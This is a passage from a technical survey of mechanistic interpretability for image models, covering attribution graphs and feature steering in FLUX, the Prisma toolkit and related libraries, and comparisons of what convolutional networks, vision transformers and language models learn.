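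The decline is much slower in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the prompt's embeddings still contribute 17 per cent directly at the lowest noise level, compared with about 1 per cent in the two FLUX models. Its graphs are also less faithful, so part of the difference may come from the method. The two FLUX models match closely, but they share an architecture, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general rule.

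Like other circuit-tracing methods, this one does not explain why the model attends to particular tokens. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines attention in Qwen-Image, another generator with double-stream blocks. Its text encoder is a chat model, which adds five tokens after the prompt to mark the conversation format. On short prompts, these five tokens received 76 per cent of the image tokens' attention to text.

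The format tokens contain almost nothing about the prompt when they enter the generator. Replacing them with their average over 100 other prompts usually left the object unchanged. Li and colleagues found that the prompt's content enters the image tokens in the first block, that the format tokens pick up the object's identity from the image tokens in the second, and that later blocks read it from the format tokens.

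If something similar happens in FLUX, part of the text stream's share is information that has already passed through the image. FLUX.1 has no such format tokens, but most of the text features that Mazur and colleagues inspected in block 18 are active on the end-of-prompt token, not on words.

### Baseball bats, dogs and cats

The other experiments were exploratory. The researchers browsed about 2,000 of the nearly 1.6 million features in the 32 transcoders and traced those that looked promising. These cases are therefore examples of what a graph can reveal and can't be used to estimate how often graphs are informative.

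The researchers did the tests more carefully than the search. They multiplied the activations of chosen features by a fixed factor, and people labelled the resulting images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Three people labelled the images in five of the ten experiments, and only one person did in the other five. The factors are extreme. A factor of −15, for example, changes an activation of 2 to −30, although a ReLU feature's activation is never negative in normal operation.

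One graph traces a text-stream feature for the phrase "baseball bat" to sources that include context features, which respond to words such as "batter" and "glove". The researchers suppressed either the bat feature or the context features in 48 images. Suppressing the bat feature replaced or removed the object in 45.8 per cent of them, compared with 6.3 per cent for the context features. In 87.5 per cent of images, suppressing the context features left an object of the same shape that no longer looked like a baseball bat. Suppressing the bat feature did this in 27.1 per cent.

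The size of that effect depends on the judge. When a vision-language model judged the images with the same instructions, the figure was 37.5 per cent instead of 87.5, because the model still identified many of the plain sticks as bats. Under both judges, the effect was more common for the context features than for the bat feature.

The graph for a cat feature contains an inhibitory connection. A text-stream feature that is active on the word "dog" has negative edges to cat features, and the researchers suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this on 36 images of dogs per condition:

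| Features given a negative factor | Factor | Images in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting feature | −60 | 0% |
| Dog features | −60 | 2.8% |
| Both | −30 and −20 | 36.1% |

The joint intervention has an effect that neither intervention has alone, but the conditions also differ in strength. The factor of −60 may have damaged the images too much for a cat to appear. The researchers acknowledge that they tested each intervention at only one or two strengths.

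A negative factor also reverses the inhibition. If the feature contributes −2 to a cat feature, a factor of 0 removes that contribution, whereas a factor of −30 turns it into +60. The experiment therefore shows that reversing the feature helps to produce a cat, but not that its normal activity prevents one. Setting the inhibiting feature to zero while suppressing the dog features would test that directly.

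A graph can help in choosing which feature to edit, as an example with reflections shows. A feature in block 12 responds to reflections in water and mirrors, and by far its strongest source is a similar feature in block 11. Suppressing either one could remove or weaken a reflection. In the images where this worked, the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of 44 for the block 11 feature and 18 of 48 for the block 12 feature. Suppressing two other block 11 features, which contributed about a hundredth as much, had no visible effect on any of 85 images. Features that are as active as the chosen one but absent from the graph would make a stricter control.

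### A colour test with equal numbers of features

The clearest test of the graphs uses objects with a usual colour. When a prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. In the graph of a feature that is active on red regions, "stop sign" contributes positively and "white" negatively, and the positive contribution is often larger.

The researchers suppressed this red feature together with three companion features from the text stream, always with a factor of −80, and varied only how they chose the companions. The companions were either the features most active on the prompt's words, the features whose activity differed most from that on a neutral prompt, the features that tended to be active together with the red feature over 48 prompts (co-activation), or sources from the graph. The researchers used eight prompts with 30 seeds each.

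The object had the requested colour in 82.1 per cent of images with companions from the graph and 76.7 per cent with companions chosen by co-activation, a difference that was not significant. Without any intervention, it had that colour in 36.2 per cent of images. Companions from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8 per cent of images compared with 21.7 per cent for those chosen by co-activation.

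However, 30 of the 33 objects destroyed with the graph's companions came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry. The outcome evidently depends much more on the prompt than on the seed, so the 240 images are closer to eight independent cases than to 240. When the vision-language model labelled the same images, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was not significant.

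The researchers also repeated this test on the other two generators, with the vision-language model as judge. The table covers only images in which the object was red before the intervention. Each cell gives the percentage of images with the requested colour, then the percentage in which the object was destroyed.

| Companions chosen by | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium |
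|---|---|---|---|
| No companions | 21.6 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 2.4 | 22.2 / 0.0 |
| Activity on the prompt's words | 52.3 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 42.2 | 36.4 / 1.0 |
| Neutral-prompt contrast | 17.1 / 82.0 | 22.9 / 77.1 | 24.2 / 63.6 |
| Co-activation | 72.1 / 18.0 | 62.7 / 31.3 | 41.4 / 57.6 |
| Attribution graph | 79.3 / 13.5 | 81.9 / 7.2 | 65.7 / 33.3 |

Companions chosen from the graph produced the requested colour most often in all three models. Their lead over companions chosen by co-activation is larger in the two new models than in schnell, where the researchers developed the method, so it is less likely that they tuned the method to one model. However, the edit destroyed a third of the objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In schnell, companions chosen by their activity on the prompt's words destroyed no objects but corrected the colour less often.

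Co-activation may be the better choice for someone who only wants schnell to generate a white stop sign, since it needs activations from 48 prompts rather than a graph that takes at least half an hour to produce. All the methods tested use the same transcoders. The researchers did not compare them with SAE steering from other work or with a closed-form edit such as TIME, which changed the default colour of generated roses.

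### Counting and negation

Some of the interventions failed. For prompts that asked for five objects, schnell drew an average of 5.31. Amplifying the text stream's features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, and amplifying those for "seven" raised it to 8.05. But amplifying the features for "five" raised it to 6.44, further from the requested number. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the model represents which number is larger but does not represent each number precisely. Another possible reason is that the researchers amplified the features by a factor of 30, and a feature that represents five at its normal strength may represent a larger number when amplified that much.

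FLUX also tends to draw a cat when the prompt asks for "a room without a cat". The word "without" activates a text-stream feature for emptiness, so the researchers amplified features of this kind. The cat was then absent from 12.5 per cent of 80 images, up from 8.75 per cent. They attribute the small effect to poor transfer from the text stream to the image stream. But suppressing the text stream's cat features removed the cat from all 80 images, so information about the cat was still reaching the image stream. The problem may therefore be that the text stream doesn't cancel the word "cat" after "without".

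## The Prisma toolkit and the community around it

Mazur and colleagues had to train 32 transcoders before they could trace any features in FLUX. People who study small language models can often skip that step because other researchers have already published the software and trained dictionaries. In 2024 Sonia Joseph launched Prisma, an open-source toolkit, to give vision researchers similar resources.

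### What language-model researchers already had

The usual library for language-model interpretability is TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022. It names each activation inside a model, and the user can attach a hook to any of them. A hook is a short function that runs when the model reaches that point and can record or replace the activation. With hooks, activation patching takes a few lines of code. According to a demo notebook for TransformerLens, the library is meant to let researchers see the result of an experiment very soon after thinking of it.

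Published dictionaries save even more work because people can download the finished weights instead of training their own. In a test of *CLT-Forge*, training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs. The stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression. The website Neuronpedia also lets people browse features without running a model.

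None of this transferred directly to images. An SAE fits only the model and layer whose activations it learned from, so a dictionary for GPT-2 is useless for CLIP. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens did not run a model's original code, as Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0*. Contributors had to rewrite every architecture to fit one common transformer inside the library, and any difference from the original could cause errors. Gorton found an error of this kind in Lucent's copy of InceptionV1. The common transformer was also designed for text, so it lacked parts that a vision transformer needs, such as a CLS token.

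### From HookedViT to 80 sets of SAE weights

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a post by Joseph and Nanda, introduced Prisma as a counterpart to TransformerLens. Joseph developed the project in Blake Richards's laboratory at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and in the community around MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The main class, HookedViT, provides named hooks for vision transformers. At first it supported ordinary ImageNet classifiers, a small version of CLIP (TinyCLIP), and a video transformer.

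The project also released nine toy vision transformers trained by Yash Vadi and Praneet Suresh. Eight use 16-pixel patches and have one to four layers, some with MLPs and some without. The ninth has three layers and uses 32-pixel patches. The larger patches make its attention easier to display, because an image has 50 tokens instead of 197 and an attention map has 2,500 entries instead of 38,809.

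Joseph's attention viewer showed some very regular heads in the first layer of a vision transformer, including a "Corner Head" and an "Edges Head" that follow the geometry of the patch grid. Joseph found this remarkable because the flattened list of patches has no explicit rows or corners. But the model adds a learned position vector to every patch, so a first-layer head can already use position.

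By 2025, Prisma gave access to more than 75 vision and video transformers and more than 80 sets of SAE weights. It also had code for training SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, which are SAEs that work on several layers or models at once. The weights cover far fewer models than the rest of the toolkit, mainly CLIP's ViT-B/32 and DINO. Some of the file names include the SAE's settings. For example, one lists CLIP's ViT-B/32, the MLP output of layer 10, an L1 coefficient of $10^{-5}$ and a dictionary 64 times as long as the activation, which makes $64\times768=49{,}152$ features. Joseph and colleagues also released the SAEs and code from their steering experiments, so others can check those results or test the same features on new images.

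### Running a patching experiment

Suppose a user wants to know which attention head makes a classifier choose "tabby cat" over "Border collie". The user loads the model as a HookedViT and picks an output measure, such as the collie's logit minus the cat's. The user then runs the model on a source image $x_A$, which it classifies as a collie, and stores the model's activations.

The user then runs a target image $x_B$, which the model classifies as a cat, with a hook on one head. The hook acts on $z$, the weighted average of values that the head has collected for the CLS token:

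$$z^{l,h}_{\text{CLS}}=\sum_j \alpha^{l,h}_{j}\,v^{l,h}_{j},\qquad z^{l,h}_{\text{CLS}}(x_B)\leftarrow z^{l,h}_{\text{CLS}}(x_A).$$

In a ViT-Base, this replaces 64 numbers, and the rest of the network runs as usual. Repeating it for every head takes 144 runs, and the results fit in a grid of 12 layers by 12 heads. The heads that change the output measure most are the candidates.

In Joseph's demonstration, head 4 in layer 11 switched the answer. The user can then display the head's attention, which here gathered information from the cat's ears and face. Another function, direct logit attribution, splits the class scores into contributions from each layer. It showed that the model began to separate the two animals from a banana at the eighth layer.

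Layer 11 is the last layer of a 12-layer model, counting from 0, so only an MLP and the classifier come after the patched head. The experiment identifies a head that delivers the decisive information, but the model may have distinguished cats from dogs much earlier. Joseph listed finding the full cat-and-dog circuit as an open problem. Prisma makes the individual steps quick, but the user still has to choose suitable images.

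### From a Discord group to conference workshops

Joseph also wanted to build a research community around Prisma. The launch post invited readers to a Discord group, encouraged them to share early results, and listed open problems from easy to advanced. One is whether vision transformers have a counterpart to induction heads, which help language models continue repeated sequences. The usual definition of an induction head depends on the order of tokens, so it does not carry over to vision transformers, where attention runs in both directions. Researchers have since worked on several of the other problems, such as using SAEs to separate the concepts mixed together in single neurons, comparing CLIP with other vision transformers, and studying diffusion models.

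Hugo Fry, who took part in MATS in the winter of 2023–24, trained one of the first SAEs on a vision transformer. The training data were CLS-token activations from a late layer of CLIP's ViT-L for about a million ImageNet images. Fry put the features on a website with a game in which visitors guess a hidden image from its active features. The game tests the features better than a gallery of hand-picked ones would, because players must use whatever features the image activates.

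The SAE also had a serious flaw in that most of its features were rarely active, and the pictures that activated them had little in common. In a smaller version, an average picture activated about 26 features, but one picture activated 6,458, or 39 per cent of the dictionary. The encoder vectors of these rare features were nearly parallel, which explains how one picture could activate so many. Fry planned to extend the work to patch tokens and all layers as part of Prisma, whose later SAEs cover both for CLIP's ViT-B/32.

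Daujotas likewise made an SAE accessible to people who do not program. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* came with open weights, a library of more than 50,000 features and a public page for trying out edits.

In June 2025 the field got its own workshop at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. The organisers included Tamar Rott Shaham, Yossi Gandelsman and Rohit Gandikota. The programme of CVPR (2025) lists a 50-minute session on Prisma. In their funding proposal on Manifund, the organisers said they knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a vision conference. They thought the vision community was smaller because safety work had concentrated on language models. Nanda gave a little money for extras such as dinners because he thought workshops help people find collaborators, but he noted that the event would take place anyway.

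The Computer Vision Foundation's proceedings for *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) contain 11 papers, including Bozoukov's study of InceptionV1. According to its website, the successor at CVPR in June 2026, *How Do Vision Models Work?*, broadened the subject from mechanisms to the scientific study of vision models in general. The foundation's 2026 proceedings for it also contain 11 papers, some of them on other kinds of explanation.

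Work on mechanisms also appears elsewhere, so the equal numbers do not mean that the field has stopped growing. Chatzoudis and colleagues presented their cross-layer transcoders for CLIP at another CVPR workshop, whose papers are in CVF's *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026). Medical imaging has a new workshop, MI4MedFM's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Medical Foundation Models* (2026). The general field of mechanistic interpretability is much larger. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended its workshop at NeurIPS 2025.

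### Tools for vision-language models

Prisma covers models that process images alone and the image encoders of models such as CLIP. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, need further tools. Most open ones consist of an image encoder, an adapter that converts its output, and a language model. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* describes VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts activations from 16 vision-language models and over 30 variants. But patching requires changing activations as well as recording them.

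*Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides hooks for both purposes in four model families: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and SmolVLM. Much of the software deals with finding the token for a given part of the picture. Qwen's adapter merges four encoder tokens into one, SmolVLM inserts markers between rows of patches, and some models crop the picture first. If a user's token numbers are off by one, the experiment may patch the wrong place without an error message.

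To demonstrate the library, Neo and colleagues studied how Qwen3-VL counts objects. They gave it 100 pictures with two to nine objects and applied the logit lens to the image tokens. The model's answer appeared among the top predictions in 95 pictures, and in 79 of these it was the most frequent number. They then set the roughly 31 image tokens where numbers appeared to zero at the start of the language model. In the next run, numbers appeared at about 12 of the remaining image tokens. Neo and colleagues describe this as a drop from 30.8 to 11.8, but they had excluded the original positions, so the 12 seem to be new ones. The model may therefore be able to write the count to other image tokens.

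They also prevented the last token of the prompt from attending to the image tokens with numbers. The answer changed for only 4 of the 100 pictures. The model may still use those tokens, because the question's tokens could attend to them and pass the count on. In a separate test on one pair of pictures, with two and seven children, replacing all the image tokens changed the answer in early layers, and replacing the text tokens changed it in late layers. The information had evidently moved from the image tokens to the text tokens in between.

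Spectra has hooks only for the language model, so a user cannot yet patch the image encoder. Neo and colleagues plan to add this.

### Releases, maintenance and users

Prisma's packaged releases fell behind its development. The release notes on Safety's *Vit-prisma* page describe version 0.1.0 as a snapshot from before hooks were added. Version 0.1.4 followed on 10 March 2024 and was still the latest package in early 2025, although the project had grown considerably by then. Anyone who wanted the newer features had to get the code from the project's repository.

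In late 2024, Snyk's *vit-prisma* page listed nine contributors and 179 stars, the bookmarks that users give a project on GitHub. Three of Prisma's SAEs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were last updated between April and June 2025 and have download counts of 2, 64 and 101. These counts are small, but users can choose among more than 80 sets of weights, and one download can serve a whole laboratory. Other groups have also used the weights. Qin and colleagues, for example, compared their sparse CLIP with a Prisma SAE. It is unclear how actively anyone maintains the toolkit now.

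TransformerLens has become less tied to text. Jonah Larson took over as its main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 in April. The new version keeps a model's original Hugging Face code and adds an adapter that maps the model's parts to standard hook names, instead of rewriting the model. It supports 48 architectures, including LLaVA, and about 9,000 models. Larson was also working on a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new architectures.

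The project has since also begun testing vision transformers, according to a copy of its change history on GitCode. If this support matures, vision researchers may no longer need a separate library for basic patching. A general library would still not replace Prisma's SAE weights and toy models.

### Missing labels, benchmarks and weights

Language researchers can now turn activations into a readable graph with one piece of software. *CLT-Forge* trains a cross-layer transcoder, searches millions of tokens for each feature's strongest examples, uses a language model to explain them, and displays the attribution graph. It works on language models such as GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Vision researchers have most of the pieces but still have to assemble them for each project. Kim and colleagues labelled 6,600 features by hand, and Yang and colleagues needed 20 hours of computing to collect the example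 images for one graph.

Automatic labelling is also less reliable for images. When Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o to label features in SDXL Turbo, they found the labels satisfactory for only one of four blocks. This is partly because a labelling model has to work out which aspect of a picture matters, such as an object, its colour or its position. A shared collection of features with tested labels would spare each group from repeating this work, but the public feature browsers by Fry and Daujotas each cover a single SAE.

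Benchmarks exist for some narrower questions. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses a large user study to build a benchmark for whether a feature responds to a single concept. RIEBench tests edits to generated images, and UnlearnCanvas tests concept removal. A feature can do well on the first benchmark without affecting the model's output, and none of the three tests whether a circuit is correct. The announcement for UC San Diego's *CVPR Tutorial* (2026) describes interpretability research as fragmented and lacking standard ways to evaluate methods.

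Public weights for large models are scarce too. Yang and colleagues released their models for Gemma 3 4B, but these cover the language model and not the image encoder. Mazur and colleagues published transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, which do not fit the newer FLUX.2 because its architecture is different. Researchers can often adapt hooks to a new model with little effort, but they have to train new dictionaries for it.

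## Which findings belong to the architecture and which to images

Vision transformers process images, as convolutional networks do, and share an architecture with most language models. Comparing the three can therefore help show where a finding comes from. If it holds for both kinds of image network but not for language models, images are its likely cause. If it holds for vision transformers and language models but not for convolutional networks, the likely cause is the transformer architecture. A finding common to all three probably comes from something more general, such as the way neural networks learn.

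The inference relies on features being absent, which is hard to establish. The Distill researchers saw gaps between InceptionV1's curve detectors, and Gorton later used an SAE to find features in those gaps. Some absences are also not evidence about architecture. For example, a text-only model lacks curve detectors because it has no curves to detect. Convolutional networks trained on text would complete the comparison, but interpretability researchers seem to have rarely studied them.

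### Other differences between the networks

Besides having a different architecture, the newer vision transformers are larger than InceptionV1 and were trained with different goals and on more data. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.2 million pictures, compared with 142 million for DINOv2 and 400 million for CLIP. Researchers also studied InceptionV1 mostly through its neurons and vision transformers mostly through SAE features, so an apparent difference between the networks may come from the methods.

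Matching size and data is not enough to remove these confounds. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) compared two ImageNet models of nearly equal size, the vision transformer DeiT-S (22 million parameters) and the convolutional network ResNet50 (23 million). When they blacked out randomly chosen squares covering half of each picture, DeiT-S still classified 70 per cent of the pictures correctly and ResNet50 only 0.1 per cent. But the squares lined up with the transformer's patches, which left half of its tokens undamaged, whereas a convolutional network's overlapping windows soon mix black squares with intact ones. DeiT-S was probably also trained on pictures with stronger random alterations, as is usual for vision transformers.

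The same study shows that training can greatly change a model's shape bias, even within one architecture. Shape bias is the share of correct decisions based on an object's shape rather than its texture. It was 0.93 for a DeiT-S trained on pictures without their normal local textures, and 0.39 for a DeiT-S that learned partly from a convolutional network's outputs.

### Comparing layers in ResNets and vision transformers

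The best-known direct comparison is from 2021. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied two ResNets and four vision transformers, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million labelled pictures. They compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold two layers' activations on the same images, with one row per image and each column's average subtracted, the linear version is

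$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The score is high when the two layers agree on which images are alike, even if their individual neurons differ.

The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's. The last third of the transformer's layers did not closely resemble any of the ResNet's. Early and late layers were also much more alike in the transformer than in the ResNet. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) supports this with newer models, finding that information about a category changed more smoothly from layer to layer in a vision transformer than in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

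Two further experiments by Raghu and colleagues point to causes. In the first, they compared groups of attention heads in a transformer's first block with the early layers of a ResNet. Heads that attend to nearby patches were the most similar to the ResNet, and similarity fell steadily as the heads attended further away, so access to distant parts of the image goes along with different early features. In the second, they removed the skip connections that carry the residual stream past one block. The layers before and after that block then had little in common, and removing the skip connections from a middle block reduced performance by 4 per cent.

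Like vision transformers, ResNets have skip connections, though these matter less in ResNets. InceptionV1 has neither skip connections nor attention, so a comparison with InceptionV1 alone cannot show which of the two produces the long chains of "green" features in Kim and colleagues' apple circuit. The chains may reflect skip connections more than attention.

Training data also mattered. The largest transformers developed local heads in their early layers when trained on JFT-300M, but not when trained only on ImageNet. Convolutional networks have this locality built in, so with enough data the two architectures become more alike in this respect. A transformer trained on 3 per cent of JFT-300M had early layers very similar to those of one trained on the full dataset, but later layers needed much more data to reach that similarity.

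CKA has a flaw that affects many comparisons of this kind. It gives unrelated networks scores above zero, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. For random activations with $d$ independent entries on $n$ images, the formula above gives about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.43 for 768 entries and 1,000 images. Reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the result further, especially for deep networks. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images for one network many times and count only similarity above what the shuffled data produce. Much of the reported convergence between vision and language models then disappears, although the models still tend to agree on which items are nearest neighbours.

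Raghu and colleagues' main results are less vulnerable to this problem because they used a version of CKA that corrects for the bias and showed all pairs of layers instead of only the best match.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Some vision transformers store information about the whole picture in the tokens for plain background patches. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2 per cent of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times the usual. These high norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training.

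The researchers trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what information they contain. The classifiers identified a patch's position with 41.7 per cent accuracy from normal tokens, but only 22.8 per cent from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were much better for recognising types of aircraft, giving 79.1 per cent accuracy against 17.1 for normal tokens, close to the CLS token's 87.3. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, with 69.0 per cent for high-norm tokens and 65.8 for normal ones.

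Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens, called registers, to the input that correspond to no part of the picture. Models trained with registers no longer had high-norm patch tokens. Registers raised the score of an object-finding algorithm from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent on one dataset when it used DINOv2's patch tokens, but slightly lowered its score when it used those of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

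When an SAE is trained on a vision transformer, a token with ten times the normal norm can contribute a hundred times as much to the squared error, so a few background patches may strongly influence training. These patches may also explain some misleading feature locations, such as the "despair" feature that was most active on a patch of floor.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) notes that language models also produce high-norm tokens, which attract excessive attention. By the inference above, this suggests that the transformer architecture makes these tokens possible. Training determines whether they appear, since the original DINO has the same basic architecture but none of them. These studies did not check convolutional networks, although measuring the norm at every grid position would be easy.

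Findings about high-norm tokens vary even among transformers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports them in several small models, whereas Darcet and colleagues had seen them only in the larger versions of DINOv2. The paper also tests two transformers that reduce the grid in stages, as convolutional networks do. Classification from high-norm tokens was only slightly more accurate than from normal ones in Swin, which restricts attention to windows (76.2 against 74.1 per cent), and less accurate in PVT (63.5 against 69.3).

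A classifier could predict the position of PVT's high-norm tokens perfectly, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these tokens help preserve spatial structure. A simpler explanation is possible. The study counted the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms as outliers, and PVT's final grid has only 49 positions for a standard picture, so each picture has about one outlier. If that outlier is always in the same place, a classifier can predict its position without using any information stored in the token.

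### One dictionary for several models

Separate SAEs are hard to compare because even two SAEs for the same model learn partly different features. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three models. These were DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and SigLIP, which learned from pictures and captions like CLIP. Each training step encodes the activation $a^{(i)}$ of one randomly chosen model and uses the code to reconstruct the activations of all three:

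$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(a^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big),\qquad \hat a^{(j)}=D^{(j)}z\quad\text{for every model } j.$$

A feature is therefore most useful if it helps to rebuild every model. To measure how evenly a feature is used, the researchers calculated

$$H_k=-\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_k^{(i)}\ln p_k^{(i)},$$

where $p_k^{(i)}$ is model $i$'s share of all the occasions on which feature $k$ is active. Equal use by all three gives 1. Equal use by two models and none by the third gives $\ln 2/\ln 3=0.63$. The results had peaks near both values, with over 1,000 features at the upper one.

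Three models can use a feature equally even if it responds to different things in each. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also counted how often a feature was active on the same patch in all three. This was true of 27 per cent of activations in DINOv2, 33 per cent in the supervised model and 34 per cent in SigLIP. Features that were often active in all three at once also contributed more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a feature that is active more often will tend to score higher on both measures.

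The shared features include colours, curves and dogs' faces. Some features were active only in DINOv2, such as those for converging perspective lines and tilted views. Since all three models are vision transformers, these differences come from training or data, and the shared features cannot show what convolutional networks have in common with transformers. Adding a ResNet to the training would be a natural next step. *SPARC* (2025) extends joint dictionaries to images and text, which could help compare vision and language.

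### Comparisons with matched training data

In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) used only models trained on ImageNet, which removed differences in training data as a confound. Their 35 models include supervised and self-supervised versions of both architectures. To measure how clearly each similarity score separates the model families, they took the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between families, then divided it by the typical spread.

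The separation between the families was 3.95 for representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between images, and 3.91 for linear CKA, but 2.09 for a score that allows any linear map from one model's activations to the other's. The families therefore differ more in how they arrange images than in what information a linear map can extract.

Wu and colleagues then combined seven scores into one and grouped the models by it. Self-supervised ResNets ended up closer to self-supervised vision transformers than to supervised ResNets, so for these models the training goal mattered more than the architecture. However, self-supervised models trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture grouped with ConvNeXt and Swin, which mix ideas from convolutional networks and transformers. The result also depends on the combined score, since representational similarity analysis alone roughly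 separated convolutional networks from transformers.

Other studies reached different conclusions about whether architecture or training matters more. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) identifies architecture as the main predictor of similarity, because transformers with very different training formed one cluster and convolutional networks another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 models on 23 datasets and found that the training goal strongly influenced whether two models' relative similarity carried over from one dataset to another, while architecture and size did not appear to. However, it measured the stability of the similarities rather than their size, and the models' properties were correlated.

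The architecture and the images probably both matter, and how much each matters depends on the measure. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) reports that 14 image encoders share their 16 main directions of variation, but also that a corrected similarity score can identify a model's type fairly reliably. Each of these scores summarises a whole layer in one number, so none can establish where a particular feature or circuit comes from.

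### Verdicts on individual findings

The table applies the inference to the main findings. "Evidence" refers to the proposed source, not to whether the finding itself is real.

| Finding | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Language models | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Yes | Yes | No curves in text | Images | Fairly strong |
| Curve circuit | Yes | Similar order of features | No curves in text | Images | Weak |
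| Progression from colours to objects | Yes | Yes | Also become more abstract | Images for the content, depth for the order | Moderate |
| Polysemantic neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither | Strong |
| Branch specialisation | In InceptionV1 | Partly, among attention heads | Partly, among attention heads | Parallel paths in a layer | Weak |
| Position detectors | Traces of vertical position | Yes | Yes | Architecture | Moderate |
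| Features tied to the patch grid | Not expected | Yes | Tokens also divide the input | Architecture | Moderate |
| CLS token gathers information | Usually an average over positions | Yes, if the model has one | Later tokens gather it | Architecture, by design | Strong |
| High-norm tokens | Not tested | In most models | Yes | Architecture and training | Moderate |
| Dense codes | No matched measurement | Often | Less often | Unclear | Weak |
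| Location of knowledge by causal tracing | Spread out in U-Nets | Depends on the model | Middle MLPs | Text encoder and method | Moderate |

Curve detectors are the best evidence that a feature can come from the images rather than the architecture. They appear in vision transformers trained with three different objectives, so labels alone cannot explain them. The evidence that the circuit behind them also comes from images is weaker, because nobody has shown that a transformer detects curves by combining lines along an arc, as InceptionV1 does.

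The progression from colours to objects may reflect a growth in abstraction common to deep networks. Kim and colleagues point out that language models also have abstract features in their middle layers. Raghu and colleagues' comparison of early layers suggests that the architecture affects the pace of this progression.

Polysemantic neurons occur in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that describes the transformers as more polysemantic. Comparing InceptionV1's neurons with those in Kim and colleagues' study would exaggerate the difference. Each InceptionV1 neuron passes through a ReLU, which favors features that align with individual neurons. The transformer neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, where no such function acts on individual coordinates. Neurons inside the transformer's MLPs would be a fairer comparison.

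Branch specialisation may arise in any network with parallel paths, whether they are convolutional branches or attention heads. InceptionV1's designers gave its branches windows of different sizes, and Raghu and colleagues found that attention in a transformer's early heads also ranges from local to global. Nobody has shown that these heads divide up curves and colours as the branches do.

A transformer's position vectors are an obvious source for its position detectors, which later features use. Kim and colleagues traced one circuit in which detectors for small areas combine into a detector for a broader area, which contributes to a feature for the left side of an object. But weight banding suggests that convolutional networks also preserve some information about position, so the two architectures differ in degree here.

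Features tied to the patch grid result from cutting a picture into separate squares. This conclusion is mainly an inference, since the only published evidence is a single corner detector. Studying a vision transformer with overlapping patches would test it directly.

The CLS token's role depends on how a model produces its answer, not on attention in general. Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers that average their patch tokens instead of using a CLS token. In those models, the patch tokens in late layers were less tied to their own positions, as in a ResNet, and each could classify the picture well by itself. Part of the apparent difference between the two architectures therefore came from the final step.

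Dense codes remain unexplained because the sparse autoencoders for images and text differed in type and training. The most striking causal tracing result, one decisive layer, appeared only in generators with a single text encoder, taken from CLIP, so we can learn little from it about images or convolution.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would vary architecture and training objective independently. It would train a convolutional network and a vision transformer of equal size on the same images, once with labels and once with a self-supervised objective such as DINO's. Researchers would repeat each of the four combinations with several random initializations, then train the same type of SAE on every network, with equal dictionary sizes and equal reconstruction accuracy. Analyzing the networks' individual neurons as well would show how much the results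 depend on using SAEs.

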